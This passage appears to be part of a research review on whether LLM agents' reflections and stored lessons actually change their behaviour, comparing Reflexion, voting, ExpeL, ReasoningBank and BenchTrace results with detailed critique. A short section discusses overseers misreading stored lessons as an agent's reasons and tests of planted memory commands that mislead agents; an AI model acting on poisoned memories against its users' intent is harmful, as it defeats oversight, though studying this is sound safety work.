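*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with a plain retry for agents that act in an environment, over up to six trials. Both agents shared the same first trial, so neither could gain from a lucky start. The tests were 100 WebShop requests and MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. The table gives the percentage solved within six trials.

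| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion helped two of the models in both environments and hurt the third in both. The largest gain, 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, had a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Shinn and colleagues found no clear benefit on WebShop in 2023, but the newer model may write better reflections about failed purchases.

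Bai and colleagues got results less favourable to reflection when they returned to two of the original Reflexion benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of tasks within six trials when it saw its reflections and 74.6% when it didn't, a gap of 1.5 points compared with 22 in the original experiment. On HotpotQA, plain retrying raised the score from 36% to 50% within five trials, and retrying with reflections raised it to 49%. Shinn and colleagues had reported that their HotpotQA baselines never solved a question they had failed at first, but here plain retrying solved 14 such questions.

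The agent with reflections and the plain retry solved similar numbers of tasks, but not all the same ones. On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the plain retry missed, and missed 13 that the plain retry solved. In further runs, the program hid the reflections before randomly chosen trials. On ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated its earlier sequence of actions in about 11% of trials when it saw its reflections and 38% when it did not. So reflection clearly changed what the agent did. Exact repeats never succeeded in these experiments, but most of the changed sequences failed too.

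### Spending the same tokens on more answers

Even with the same number of trials, an agent that reflects usually uses more tokens than one that simply tries again, because it writes reflections and then reads them. Those extra tokens could be used for more attempts instead.

Without an evaluator, the agent needs some way to choose among its attempts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and returns its most common answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

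Majority voting works because wrong answers tend to be scattered while right ones agree. If a question has only two possible answers and the model is right with probability p each time, three votes produce the right answer with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will be correct 65% of the time, but if it answers correctly 40% of the time, the majority will be correct only 35% of the time. More votes push the result further towards 100% or 0%, so voting cannot correct an error that the model makes most of the time. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or labels, so it does not directly suit tasks such as writing trick questions.

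*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared majority voting (self-consistency) with Reflexion on five test sets, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each method could make about 20 model calls per question, which for Reflexion meant ten attempts and nine reflections. Voting did better on four of the test sets and about as well on HotpotQA. Reflexion sometimes got worse as its budget grew.

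That study reported no margins of error, so Mirzaei (2026) repeated the comparison in *Sample More, Reflect Less* with small Qwen2.5 models on 150 questions from each of two maths tests. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated and compared its accuracy with that of a majority vote using the same number of tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably more accurate than the vote, and in ten the method was reliably less accurate. With the 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths, a single answer used 543 tokens and was right 66.7% of the time. Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens and was no more accurate, while a vote using the same number of tokens was right 73.0% of the time.

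Reflexion had no effect with the smallest model, which judged all its answers correct and so never retried. Mirzaei also tested a version that had to reflect three times, which scored 4 to 10 points below the vote. None of the methods received outside feedback, so the results fit the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that models revise poorly when they rely on their own judgement. They are weak evidence about agents that can run tests or observe an environment.

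Agents that use tools face a different trade-off, because each new attempt repeats the searches as well as the reasoning. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared four additions to a ReAct agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first checked the finished answer once and could rewrite it but not search again. The second and third ran the agent three times, then either took a vote or had the model combine the results. The fourth was Reflexion with up to seven trials. The table gives accuracy, with token use as a multiple of plain ReAct's in brackets.

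| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| One check of the answer | 39.2% (1.4×) | 63.7% (1.7×) | 85.9% (1.3×) |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% (3.0×) | 63.3% (3.1×) | 79.2% (3.1×) |
| Three runs combined by the model | 42.8% (3.9×) | 66.7% (4.3×) | 87.7% (3.7×) |
| Reflexion | 46.0% (5.1×) | 78.4% (5.3×) | 84.7% (1.5×) |

On GSM8K, the single check was clearly worth the extra tokens. It used about 10,000 for each additional correct answer, compared with about 22,000 for Reflexion and 85,000 for combining three runs. On the other two tests, it added less than two points.

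On HotpotQA, voting achieved most of Reflexion's gain with half the extra tokens, although Simhadri describes the sampling methods as even more resource-intensive than Reflexion there. Scores varied by several points between repeated runs, so the methods' ranking is uncertain.

Reflexion looks best on FEVER, where it gained 16 points, but it stopped as soon as its answer matched the answer key, which the voting methods never used. Simhadri therefore treats both Reflexion's accuracy and its token use as optimistic. The study also has no agent that retries with the key but without reflections, so it cannot separate the value of the reflections from that of the key.

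FEVER has only three labels, so an agent that tried a different one after each failure would be right by the third trial. Given seven trials, Reflexion still failed on more than a fifth of the claims. Simhadri examined the 97 failures that used the most tokens in one run and found that the agent had kept giving the same answer in 84 of them.

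## Experiments that alter the text of the reflection

In most of the FEVER failures that Simhadri examined, the agent kept giving the same wrong answer after reflecting on it. It may have ignored its reflections, or they may have led it back to that answer. An experimenter can't tell which from the score, but can find out by changing the text of a reflection and rerunning the agent to see whether its behaviour changes.

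Deleting the reflection is not a sufficient test, because an agent might benefit from having any text at all in that part of the prompt. Let S be the agent's success rate with a given text in place. The benefit of a lesson then splits into two parts:

S(lesson) − S(nothing) = [S(lesson) − S(symbols)] + [S(symbols) − S(nothing)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of the lesson's content, which is all that experience faithfulness concerns. The second is the effect of having any text there at all.

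### A person edits the agent's thoughts

Yao and colleagues showed early on that editing an agent's written thoughts can change its actions. In one ALFWorld run, a ReAct agent failed after writing a thought that contained a made-up claim. A person deleted the claim and added hints to a later thought. The agent then acted in line with the edited thoughts and completed the task. ReAct's ALFWorld agents always picked the most likely next word, so a rerun without the edits should have failed in the same way, and the edits almost certainly caused the success.

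This is a single run, though, and the hints came from a person who could see what had gone wrong. The agent followed those hints, but its own reflections may be too poor to have the same effect. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study to later work.

### Changing the thoughts in ReAct's examples

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They extended the experiments in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, which the same three researchers had published a year earlier. A ReAct prompt for ALFWorld contains two worked examples with thoughts, and the researchers rewrote these examples in several ways:

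- They moved all the thoughts to the start of the example.
- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- They showed actions that fail, in place of guidance on what to do next.
- They added an explanation to each failed action, for example that the agent is not holding the object.
- They used two examples of a different type of task, with ordinary thoughts.

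The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved. The two GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks and the others 60.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts at start | Placebo | Failed actions | Failures explained | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 44.7 | 5.2 |
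| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The last column shows the clearest result. When the examples came from a different type of task, every model failed almost every time, even though the task types share most of their actions. GPT-3.5 Turbo also fell to 1.6% when the researchers only replaced the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly imitates examples that resemble its task, and that the placement and content of the thoughts matter very little.

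The evidence on content is more mixed than that. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better with the placebo than with real thoughts, but both did better still with no thoughts at all. The other two models, which ReAct did help, lost 10 and 27 points when the placebo replaced the thoughts. Claude 3 Opus solved about 16 fewer tasks out of 60, which is unlikely to be chance. So the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered in the models that benefited from thoughts in the first place. (In the 2024 version, GPT-3.5 Instruct scored only 44.7% with ordinary ReAct, so the placebo appeared to cost it just 4 points.)

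All four models scored lower when the examples explained the failed actions than when they only showed them. The difference was small for the GPT-3.5 models but more than 20 points for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These explanations are the closest thing to reflections in the experiment, but they are not reflections in Reflexion's sense, because a person wrote them in advance for other tasks.

One transcript shows how a thought can mislead an agent. A ReAct agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. After finding the pencil, it wrote that it needed another shelf because shelf 1 was empty, then that it needed an empty shelf because shelf 2 had a mug on it. It never completed the task. When given examples that explained failed actions, the agent wrote that nothing had happened because it was not at shelf 1, and then completed the task. In other cases, the agent could not act on its thoughts. The action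 after a thought was invalid about 40% of the time with GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These experiments changed only the worked examples, and the agent's own thoughts during the run were left unedited. The models copied the style of the examples closely, so the changes probably affected the agent's thoughts too, but the results cannot show how an agent responds to a particular thought of its own. Formatting also affected some scores. GPT-4o failed every ALFWorld task in every condition because it added justifications to its actions, which the program could not parse. On WebShop, no model scored above 8% in any condition, so an effect would be hard to detect.

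### Replacing lessons and past trajectories

Zhao and colleagues (a different group from ExpeL's) ran the largest set of experiments on stored experience. They tested ExpeL, ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a short collection of rules of thumb, solution templates and pieces of code, and revises it after each task. G-Memory stores the experience of a team of agents and gives each agent the parts that seem relevant. The experiments covered nine environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop, FEVER and WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. Zhao and colleagues used 13 models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but did not test every model with every system.

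Three of the four systems give the agent both short lessons and full trajectories from past tasks, and ReasoningBank gives it only lessons. Zhao and colleagues altered the two kinds of text separately:

| Alteration | Lessons | Past trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Introductory line kept, lessons deleted | Introductory line kept, trajectories deleted |
| Corrupt | Error markers in place of some words | Not used |
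| Shuffle | Not used | Steps in random order |
| Irrelevant | General remarks, for example about art and literature | Trajectories from unrelated tasks |
| Filler | Strings of symbols such as $$$ and ### | Not used |

Altering the trajectories usually lowered performance a lot. With Qwen3-235B, a G-Memory team solved 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks. It solved 47.8% when unrelated trajectories replaced the curated ones in its prompts, but still solved 77.6% when symbols replaced the lessons. With GPT-5.2, the team's success rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps of its own past trajectories. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ExpeL scored 53% on HotpotQA with its original lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

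The same pattern appeared in six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In ExpeL, the model that acts also writes the lessons, so a larger model should have better lessons. The larger models solved more tasks but were no more sensitive to changes in the lessons.

ReasoningBank gives agents no trajectories to copy, and its results suggest that the availability of trajectories does not explain why the lessons had little effect. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent did worse without lessons in all four groups of WebArena tasks, but it did about as well with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or symbols as with the real lessons. Nearly all the benefit was therefore in the second bracket of the equation above. Altering the lessons made similarly little difference with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

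Perhaps any text labelled as past experience makes the agent reason more carefully, particularly since ReasoningBank's prompt requires the agent to discuss at each step whether to apply the lessons. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why the lessons had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that many lessons are too vague or do not fit the task. They looked at WebArena tasks that a ReasoningBank agent solved without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three groups: the lessons distracted the agent from its goal, the agent relied on wrong assumptions (for example, about page layout), or it jumped to a conclusion without checking. The table gives the percentage of failures in each group.

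| Tasks | Model | Distracted | Wrong assumptions | Jumped to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Shopping | Qwen3-32B | 79.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Shopping | Qwen3-14B | 74.3 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Site management | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| Site management | Qwen3-32B | 75.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Site management | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
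| Reddit | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Reddit | Qwen3-32B | 61.9 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Reddit | Qwen3-14B | 60.9 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Maps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Maps | Qwen3-32B | 74.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Maps | Qwen3-14B | 72.7 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

Distraction was the main type of failure in the Qwen models, while Gemini's failures were spread more evenly across types. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the agents' output was partly random and an agent could fail a task on one run that it had solved on another.

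The failures are also hard to reconcile with the claim that agents ignore their lessons. In one case, an agent had to list a shop's Anker chargers. It cited one lesson and typed a precise search phrase, but never submitted the search. It then cited another lesson, on what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user that there were no Anker chargers. Without lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found them. The first agent was using its lessons, and they seem to have made it do worse.

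In another case, a customer asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and gave that total. The agent without lessons opened the details of a different order, and the evaluation counted its answer as correct. But another transcript in the same paper gives that order's date as May 2023, so the answer was probably about the wrong order. Such errors would put some cases in the table that don't belong there.

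The second explanation is that the current trajectory crowds out the lessons. To estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's output, Zhao and colleagues measured how sensitive the output was to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. For a part of the prompt with n tokens, the score is roughly

I = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers for token i, and L is the loss, which measures how improbable a given output is under the model. In ExpeL agents built on Qwen3 models, the lessons had low scores throughout the network, past trajectories had moderate ones, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers. But the researchers measured these scores just before the agent's final action, which may depend only on what the agent has just observed, even if a lesson determined where it looked first.

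The third explanation is that the model already knows enough to do some tasks without stored experience, which makes those tasks a poor test of whether it uses that experience. With Qwen3-32B, ExpeL answered 62% of questions correctly on one test of multi-step questions and 48% on another. Altering the lessons or the trajectories never changed either score by more than 5 points.

### How far the results reach

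Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by behaviour, but their main experiments measure success, which can stay the same when the agent's actions change. In the charger case, the lessons changed the agent's actions, at least in one pair of runs. An unchanged success rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored its lessons.

Several of the tests were also small. On 100 HotpotQA questions, a score near 53% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a real effect of that size could easily go unnoticed. The damage to the trajectories was much too large to be explained by sampling error.

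The corrupted lessons were sometimes still usable. In the published example, a lesson recommends refining a search that keeps returning wrong results. The corrupted version replaces a few words with error markers, but the advice to refine the search is still legible. An agent that followed this advice would have looked unfaithful even though it was using the lesson. The symbols and irrelevant remarks are better tests because they contain no advice to follow.

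Reflexion was not among the four systems, and its reflections can include facts about the room the agent returns to. There is some evidence that these reflections affect behaviour. Bai and colleagues found that a Reflexion agent on ALFWorld exactly repeated its earlier actions far less often when it could see its reflections. Dixit and colleagues found that a Reflexion agent's memory could stop it from solving tasks that it could solve without one.

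Past trajectories may have a larger effect than lessons because they are easier to imitate. An agent can copy actions directly from a trajectory, but it has to turn a lesson into actions first. This would also explain why the performance of ReAct agents collapsed when their examples came from another type of task. It would not mean that agents understand trajectories better than lessons, since an agent can copy an unsuitable example as readily as a suitable one.

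### Lessons that change the next choice

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) avoided the problem of success rates by looking at a single choice. It used 256 invented situations, each with a routine job and two tools. According to a log of several hundred runs, one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, the agent had used the better tool, which happened to fail. Following ReasoningBank's instructions, a model wrote a lesson about this run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

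Averaged over 11 current models, the agent chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with this lesson in its prompt. The rate was 0.4% both when an irrelevant fact replaced the lesson and when the model had written the lesson after the better tool succeeded. The agent had the same log and the same information about the failure in all three conditions, so the text of the lesson caused the difference.

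The lesson had an effect only when combined with the reported failure. When the agent read the same lesson after a successful run, it chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The effect was 4 points when the log stated that failures were independent and 18 points when it did not. In the second case, a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had developed a fault, so switching was not always a clear mistake.

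Results varied widely around the average. When given the lesson from the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 were between 10% and 17%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed a small effect, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after using the better one. Each model read only its own lessons, so these three may have written better lessons or been better at overruling bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out in one lesson that a single failure was to be expected.

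An effect is easier to find in this setting than in the one Zhao and colleagues used, because the agent makes one choice between two options and the lesson concerns exactly that choice. Web tasks take many steps, and a lesson about searching carefully may not favour any particular action. Together, the results suggest that agents can follow a lesson closely when it bears directly on the next decision, but that many stored lessons don't bear on it directly.

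Nakayashiki's results also show why a low faithfulness score isn't necessarily bad. A model that reads a mistaken lesson, checks the log and sticks with the better tool is making the right choice. Zhao and colleagues' definition would still class it as unfaithful to its experience, because it behaves the same whatever the lesson contains.

### Tying each diagnosis to an action

A reflection might also have no effect because the program doesn't use it. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested this with forecasts of armed conflict. Llama 3.3 70B received 60 days of evidence on a conflict and had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of the recent level. Violence escalated in 65 of the 310 cases, which came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine.

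The main measure was again F1, which here combines precision (P), the share of predicted escalations that happened, with recall (R), the share of actual escalations that the model predicted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one that doesn't correctly predict any escalations. A low value of either P or R lowers it, so a model cannot score well by predicting only the one or two most obvious cases.

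In the full system, the model answered five diagnostic questions about the evidence and then named its main type of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources or outdated evidence. The program gave a different instruction for each type, such as to compare the sources one by one or to give more weight to recent events. Other conditions removed parts of this procedure. The last column below gives the approximate number of escalations the model predicted, calculated from its F1 and recall.

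| Condition | F1 | Escalations caught (of 65) | Escalations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without reflection | 0.278 | 25 | 115 |
| Free reflection | 0.297 | 33 | 157 |
| Diagnostic questions, one general instruction | 0.296 | 33 | 158 |
| Questions and named types, one general instruction | 0.304 | 33 | 152 |
| Types assigned at random, a different instruction for each | 0.338 | 38 | 160 |
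| Types chosen by the model, a different instruction for each | 0.379 | 44 | 167 |

The diagnostic questions did not raise the score above that of free reflection, and naming the type of uncertainty added almost nothing. The score rose when the program paired each diagnosis with its own instruction. Nemkova and Indukuri conclude that a diagnosis helps only if it changes what the model does next.

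The evidence for this is suggestive at best. On Llama, no difference between neighbouring conditions was statistically significant. Even the difference between the full system and no reflection was significant by one method but not by another. With GPT-4o, a separate instruction for each type did significantly better than one general instruction, but random types scored slightly higher than types the model had chosen (0.345 against 0.328), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a correct diagnosis matters. In 12 countries outside the main test, the full system scored 0.280, compared with 0.290 for reflection with a general instruction and 0.260 for no reflection.

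A forecaster that predicted escalation every time would have had an F1 of about 0.347, higher than every condition on Llama except the full system. Free reflection caught eight more escalations than no reflection, but it predicted escalation about 42 more times. When it predicted escalation, it was right about 21% of the time, which is also how often violence escalated. The full system was right 26% of the time, so it may have had some skill.

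A simpler explanation for the gain is that comparing sources may have been a poor instruction for this task, so replacing it would have helped whatever the diagnosis. The general instruction always told the model to compare its sources. The full system told it to explore other possible forecasts whenever it diagnosed ambiguity, which was in about three quarters of cases. With random types, too, the model received the instruction to compare sources in only about one case in six. One test would be to tell the model in every case to explore other forecasts.

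### Reading a lesson as a reason

Experiments with ReasoningBank show that an agent may do just as well with symbols in place of a stored lesson, so it can be a mistake to read the lesson as the reason for the agent's actions. Yao and colleagues count it as an advantage of ReAct that people can see the basis for an agent's actions by reading its reasoning. An overseer might treat stored lessons the same way, for example by taking "always check the full order history" as the reason an agent opened the complete list of orders.

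Someone trying to correct an agent could make the same mistake. Suppose an ExpeL agent keeps making unsuitable purchases, and its overseer finds a bad rule in its memory and rewrites it. The agent's prompt also contains trajectories from past tasks, which seem to influence it more than the rules do. If those trajectories include similar purchases, the agent may keep making them even though its rules now look sensible.

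An explicit reference to a lesson is better evidence, but an agent can cite a lesson to support something it would have done anyway. To check, the overseer can rerun the task several times with the lesson, without it, and with an unrelated text in its place, and compare the actions as well as the results. The choice of replacement text matters. Kimi K3 never obeyed a bare command in its memory to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 cases, yet each sometimes switched to that tool after reading a lesson it had written itself. An overseer who tested these models only with planted commands would wrongly conclude that bad memories could not mislead them.

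## Tests of whether agents avoid a failure they have met before

An agent's success rate cannot show whether it has stopped making a particular mistake, partly because the agent may never return to the situation where it went wrong. Weatherhead and colleagues could count repeated types of failure because their models did the same writing task each time. An agent that moves through a house or a website is harder to test because the experimenter first has to return it to the point where it failed.

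### Restarting just before a known failure

*BenchTrace* tests this with recorded episodes. Huang and colleagues collected 1,821 episodes from six tasks: ALFWorld, Jericho (text adventure games), BabyAI (grid navigation), ScienceWorld (science experiments), shopping for product bundles, and planning group trips. When an agent stopped improving, people helped it so that the collection would also include mistakes from later in a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked where each important failure happened and what caused it, and a person resolved cases where their labels differed.

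Some of these failures happen at a single step, such as repeating an action that the game has just rejected. Others extend over many steps, such as walking back and forth between the same two rooms. The test has three stages:

1. The agent receives a recorded episode that contains a certain type of failure, and updates its memory in whatever way its method prescribes.
2. In harder versions, it then receives several more episodes, none of which contains that type of failure.
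3. The program restores a recorded episode to the point just before the same type of failure occurred, and the agent carries on from there.

The failure avoidance rate (FAR) is the share of the 3,564 test cases in which the agent avoids the target failure. A program decides this by comparing the environment's replies with those in the recording. For a single-step failure, the agent must never receive a reply that occurred during the recorded failure. For a multi-step failure, no stretch of the new episode may reproduce half or more of the recorded replies.

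This rule is only a rough guide. An agent that does something else and achieves nothing counts as having avoided the failure. In ALFWorld, a new mistake could count as a repeat of the old one, because many different invalid actions get the reply "Nothing happens". Huang and colleagues checked 180 cases and kept the 132 in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human agreed. The program's label was right in 81.8% of those (88.6% for single-step failures and 74.2% for longer ones). It was probably right less often in the other 48, which were hard enough that the two judges disagreed.

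Labelling errors also make differences between agents look smaller. If the program mislabels a share e of the cases in both directions, a true rate F appears as

F′ = F(1 − e) + (1 − F)e = e + (1 − 2e)F

With e at 18%, a true gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as a gap of about 6.

In *BenchTrace*'s separate question test, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B noticed a failure in 94% of episodes. However, the test asked whether the agent's performance had room for improvement, and every episode contained a failure, so a model that always said yes would apparently have scored 100%. On trip planning, where the mistakes were subtle, the two models said yes only 60% and 66% of the time.

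### Reflexion and other memory methods

Huang and colleagues compared ReAct, which keeps no memory between episodes, with Reflexion and several other methods. Among the others, retrieval adds similar past episodes to the prompt. ReMem has the model reason about and consolidate its stored memories, MemRL learns which memories are worth retrieving, and EvoTest rewrites the agent's main instructions as well as its memory. The table gives FAR in per cent.

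| Task and model | ReAct | Reflexion | Retrieval | ReMem | MemRL | EvoTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho, Qwen3-32B | 30.1 | 31.9 | 29.0 | 43.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B | 15.4 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 27.4 | 28.5 | 21.3 |
| BabyAI, Qwen3-32B | 24.0 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-32B | 51.2 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Shopping, Qwen3-32B | 57.8 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
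| Trip planning, Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 35.9 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| Jericho, GPT-4.1 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 17.2 |

On Jericho and ALFWorld, Reflexion did slightly better than ReAct with Qwen3-32B and slightly worse with GPT-4.1. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 500 cases, so chance could easily produce gaps of two points. Labelling errors might hide part of a gain, but not a large gain. Reflexion's best result was a gain of almost 7 points on ScienceWorld, and its worst was a 4-point drop on shopping.

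Other methods gained much more in some settings. ReMem raised FAR by 12 to 13 points on Jericho and ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B, and MemRL raised it by 17 points on ALFWorld with GPT-4.1. So memory can help an agent avoid old failures, but the gains varied by benchmark and model. On Jericho with GPT-4.1, no method beat ReAct by as much as one point.

FAR and the score often did not rise together. Qwen3-32B won 33.5% of BabyAI episodes with ReMem and 4.9% with ReAct, but it avoided the target failure less often with ReMem. On Jericho, ReMem raised FAR by 13 points and the score by only 0.3. Huang and colleagues argue that avoiding a failure is progress even when the score stays flat, since a hard game may require a long series of correct moves before it awards more points.

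On Jericho, Reflexion may have helped Qwen3-32B escape from the old mistake sooner rather than avoid it. The model repeated the target failure 3.31 times per case with ReAct and 1.89 times with Reflexion. These counts need some caution, because they must define a repeat differently from the avoidance measure. On ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 with ReAct failed to avoid the target failure in 81.5% of cases, which should mean at least 0.8 repeats per case, but the published count is 0.28.

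Reflexion looks far better in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), which reports ordinary success rates. Reflexion beat ReAct with each of three newer models on each of ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. With Gemma 4 31B, for example, success on ALFWorld was 72.7% for ReAct and 98.0% for Reflexion. Part of the contrast may arise because Reflexion restarts the task. A reflection such as "the lamp is on desk 1" then helps the agent choose a better route from the beginning, so that it never gets near the old mistake. *BenchTrace* starts the agent just before the mistake, when advice about the route comes too late.

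### Does a better reflection prevent more repeats?

Across all six tasks, Huang and colleagues also checked whether agents avoided single-step failures more often when the model had understood the original failure.

| What the model got right | Cases | FAR when right | FAR otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the failure | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Noticed and located it | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
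| Noticed, located and diagnosed it | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

FAR was 11 points higher when the reflection was fully correct, but lower when it got the location right. The 363 fully correct cases are among the 745 with the right location, so the table implies a FAR of only about 21% for the other 382, in which the model found the right steps but misdiagnosed the cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that a location without a correct diagnosis gives the agent nothing to act on and may mislead it. For example, an agent that knows it failed at a locked door but blames the wording of its command will keep rewording it.

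This is a correlation, and it could have other explanations. FAR without any memory ranged from about 15% on ALFWorld to 58% on shopping, so the pooled figures partly depend on which tasks the correct reflections came from. Simple mistakes may also be easier to explain and to avoid. The correctness scores also appear to come from the question test, and the text an agent stored in its memory could have been better or worse than the model's answers on that test. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by randomly giving the same agent a correct or an incorrect diagnosis and restarting it at the same point.

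### Forgetting, and lessons in the wrong place

In practice, an agent does other things between a failure and the next chance to repeat it. The next table gives FAR on Jericho with Qwen3-32B when the agent was tested again on the episode it had learned from. The columns show the total number of episodes the agent had received, including that one.

| Method | 1 episode | 5 episodes | 10 episodes |
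|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as other episodes accumulate. EvoTest's fall from 48.1% to 16.7% fits this, as does the steady result for ReMem, which sorts and condenses its memories. But ReAct, which had no lesson to forget, also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%. The cases in the last column were probably harder, or there were just few of them. The percentages in that column look like one, two or four cases out of about a dozen. EvoTest's lead over ReAct shrank from 25 points to 8, which is weak evidence of forgetting.

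A lesson can also persist and do harm in another situation. One reflection from *Detective*, a Jericho game, was to always go north from the Chief's office and never enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home. These facts help only in that part of the game. Another reflection on the same task was to read any document the agent picks up, which could help in many games.

Huang and colleagues tested transfer by taking the first failure from a different game. After one such episode, all six memory methods scored lower than ReAct. AutoSkill, which stores experience as reusable skills, had the highest FAR (46.2%, against 26.7% for ReAct) but the lowest score (17.6, against 23.9). It seems to have avoided the old mistake but played worse overall. After ten episodes, the difference in scores had mostly disappeared, perhaps because more varied experience made the agents less rigid.

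*More Memory, Worse Agents* gives a more extreme example. With Llama 4 Scout, ExpeL solved 7.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 29.3% for plain ReAct, but with Qwen3-Coder-Next, ExpeL raised success from 70.4% to 88.0%. The paper also describes how a bad rule could return after being deleted. The program stores trajectories in which the agent acted on the rule, and the model later derives the same rule from them.

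*Sentry* (2026) reports that keeping lessons about failures in the prompt all the time did more harm, on average, when the failure did not arise than good when it did. A lesson such as "broaden the query after repeated empty searches" applies only in a certain state, and nobody knows at the start of a task whether the agent will reach it.

### Fewer mistakes without better choices

Even when memory reduces one kind of mistake, the agent may not get better at the task. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artifact-to-Capability* with Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the board as a list of coordinates, and without memory about half its moves landed on occupied points. The model played games, wrote Reflexion-style notes about them, and then chose moves in 1,876 fixed positions with and without the notes.

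In positions from real games, the notes changed between 60% and 78% of the moves. Two runs without notes differed in 47%, because the model picks its moves partly at random, so the notes clearly had some effect. The share of good moves also rose, from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. That share is the product of two others:
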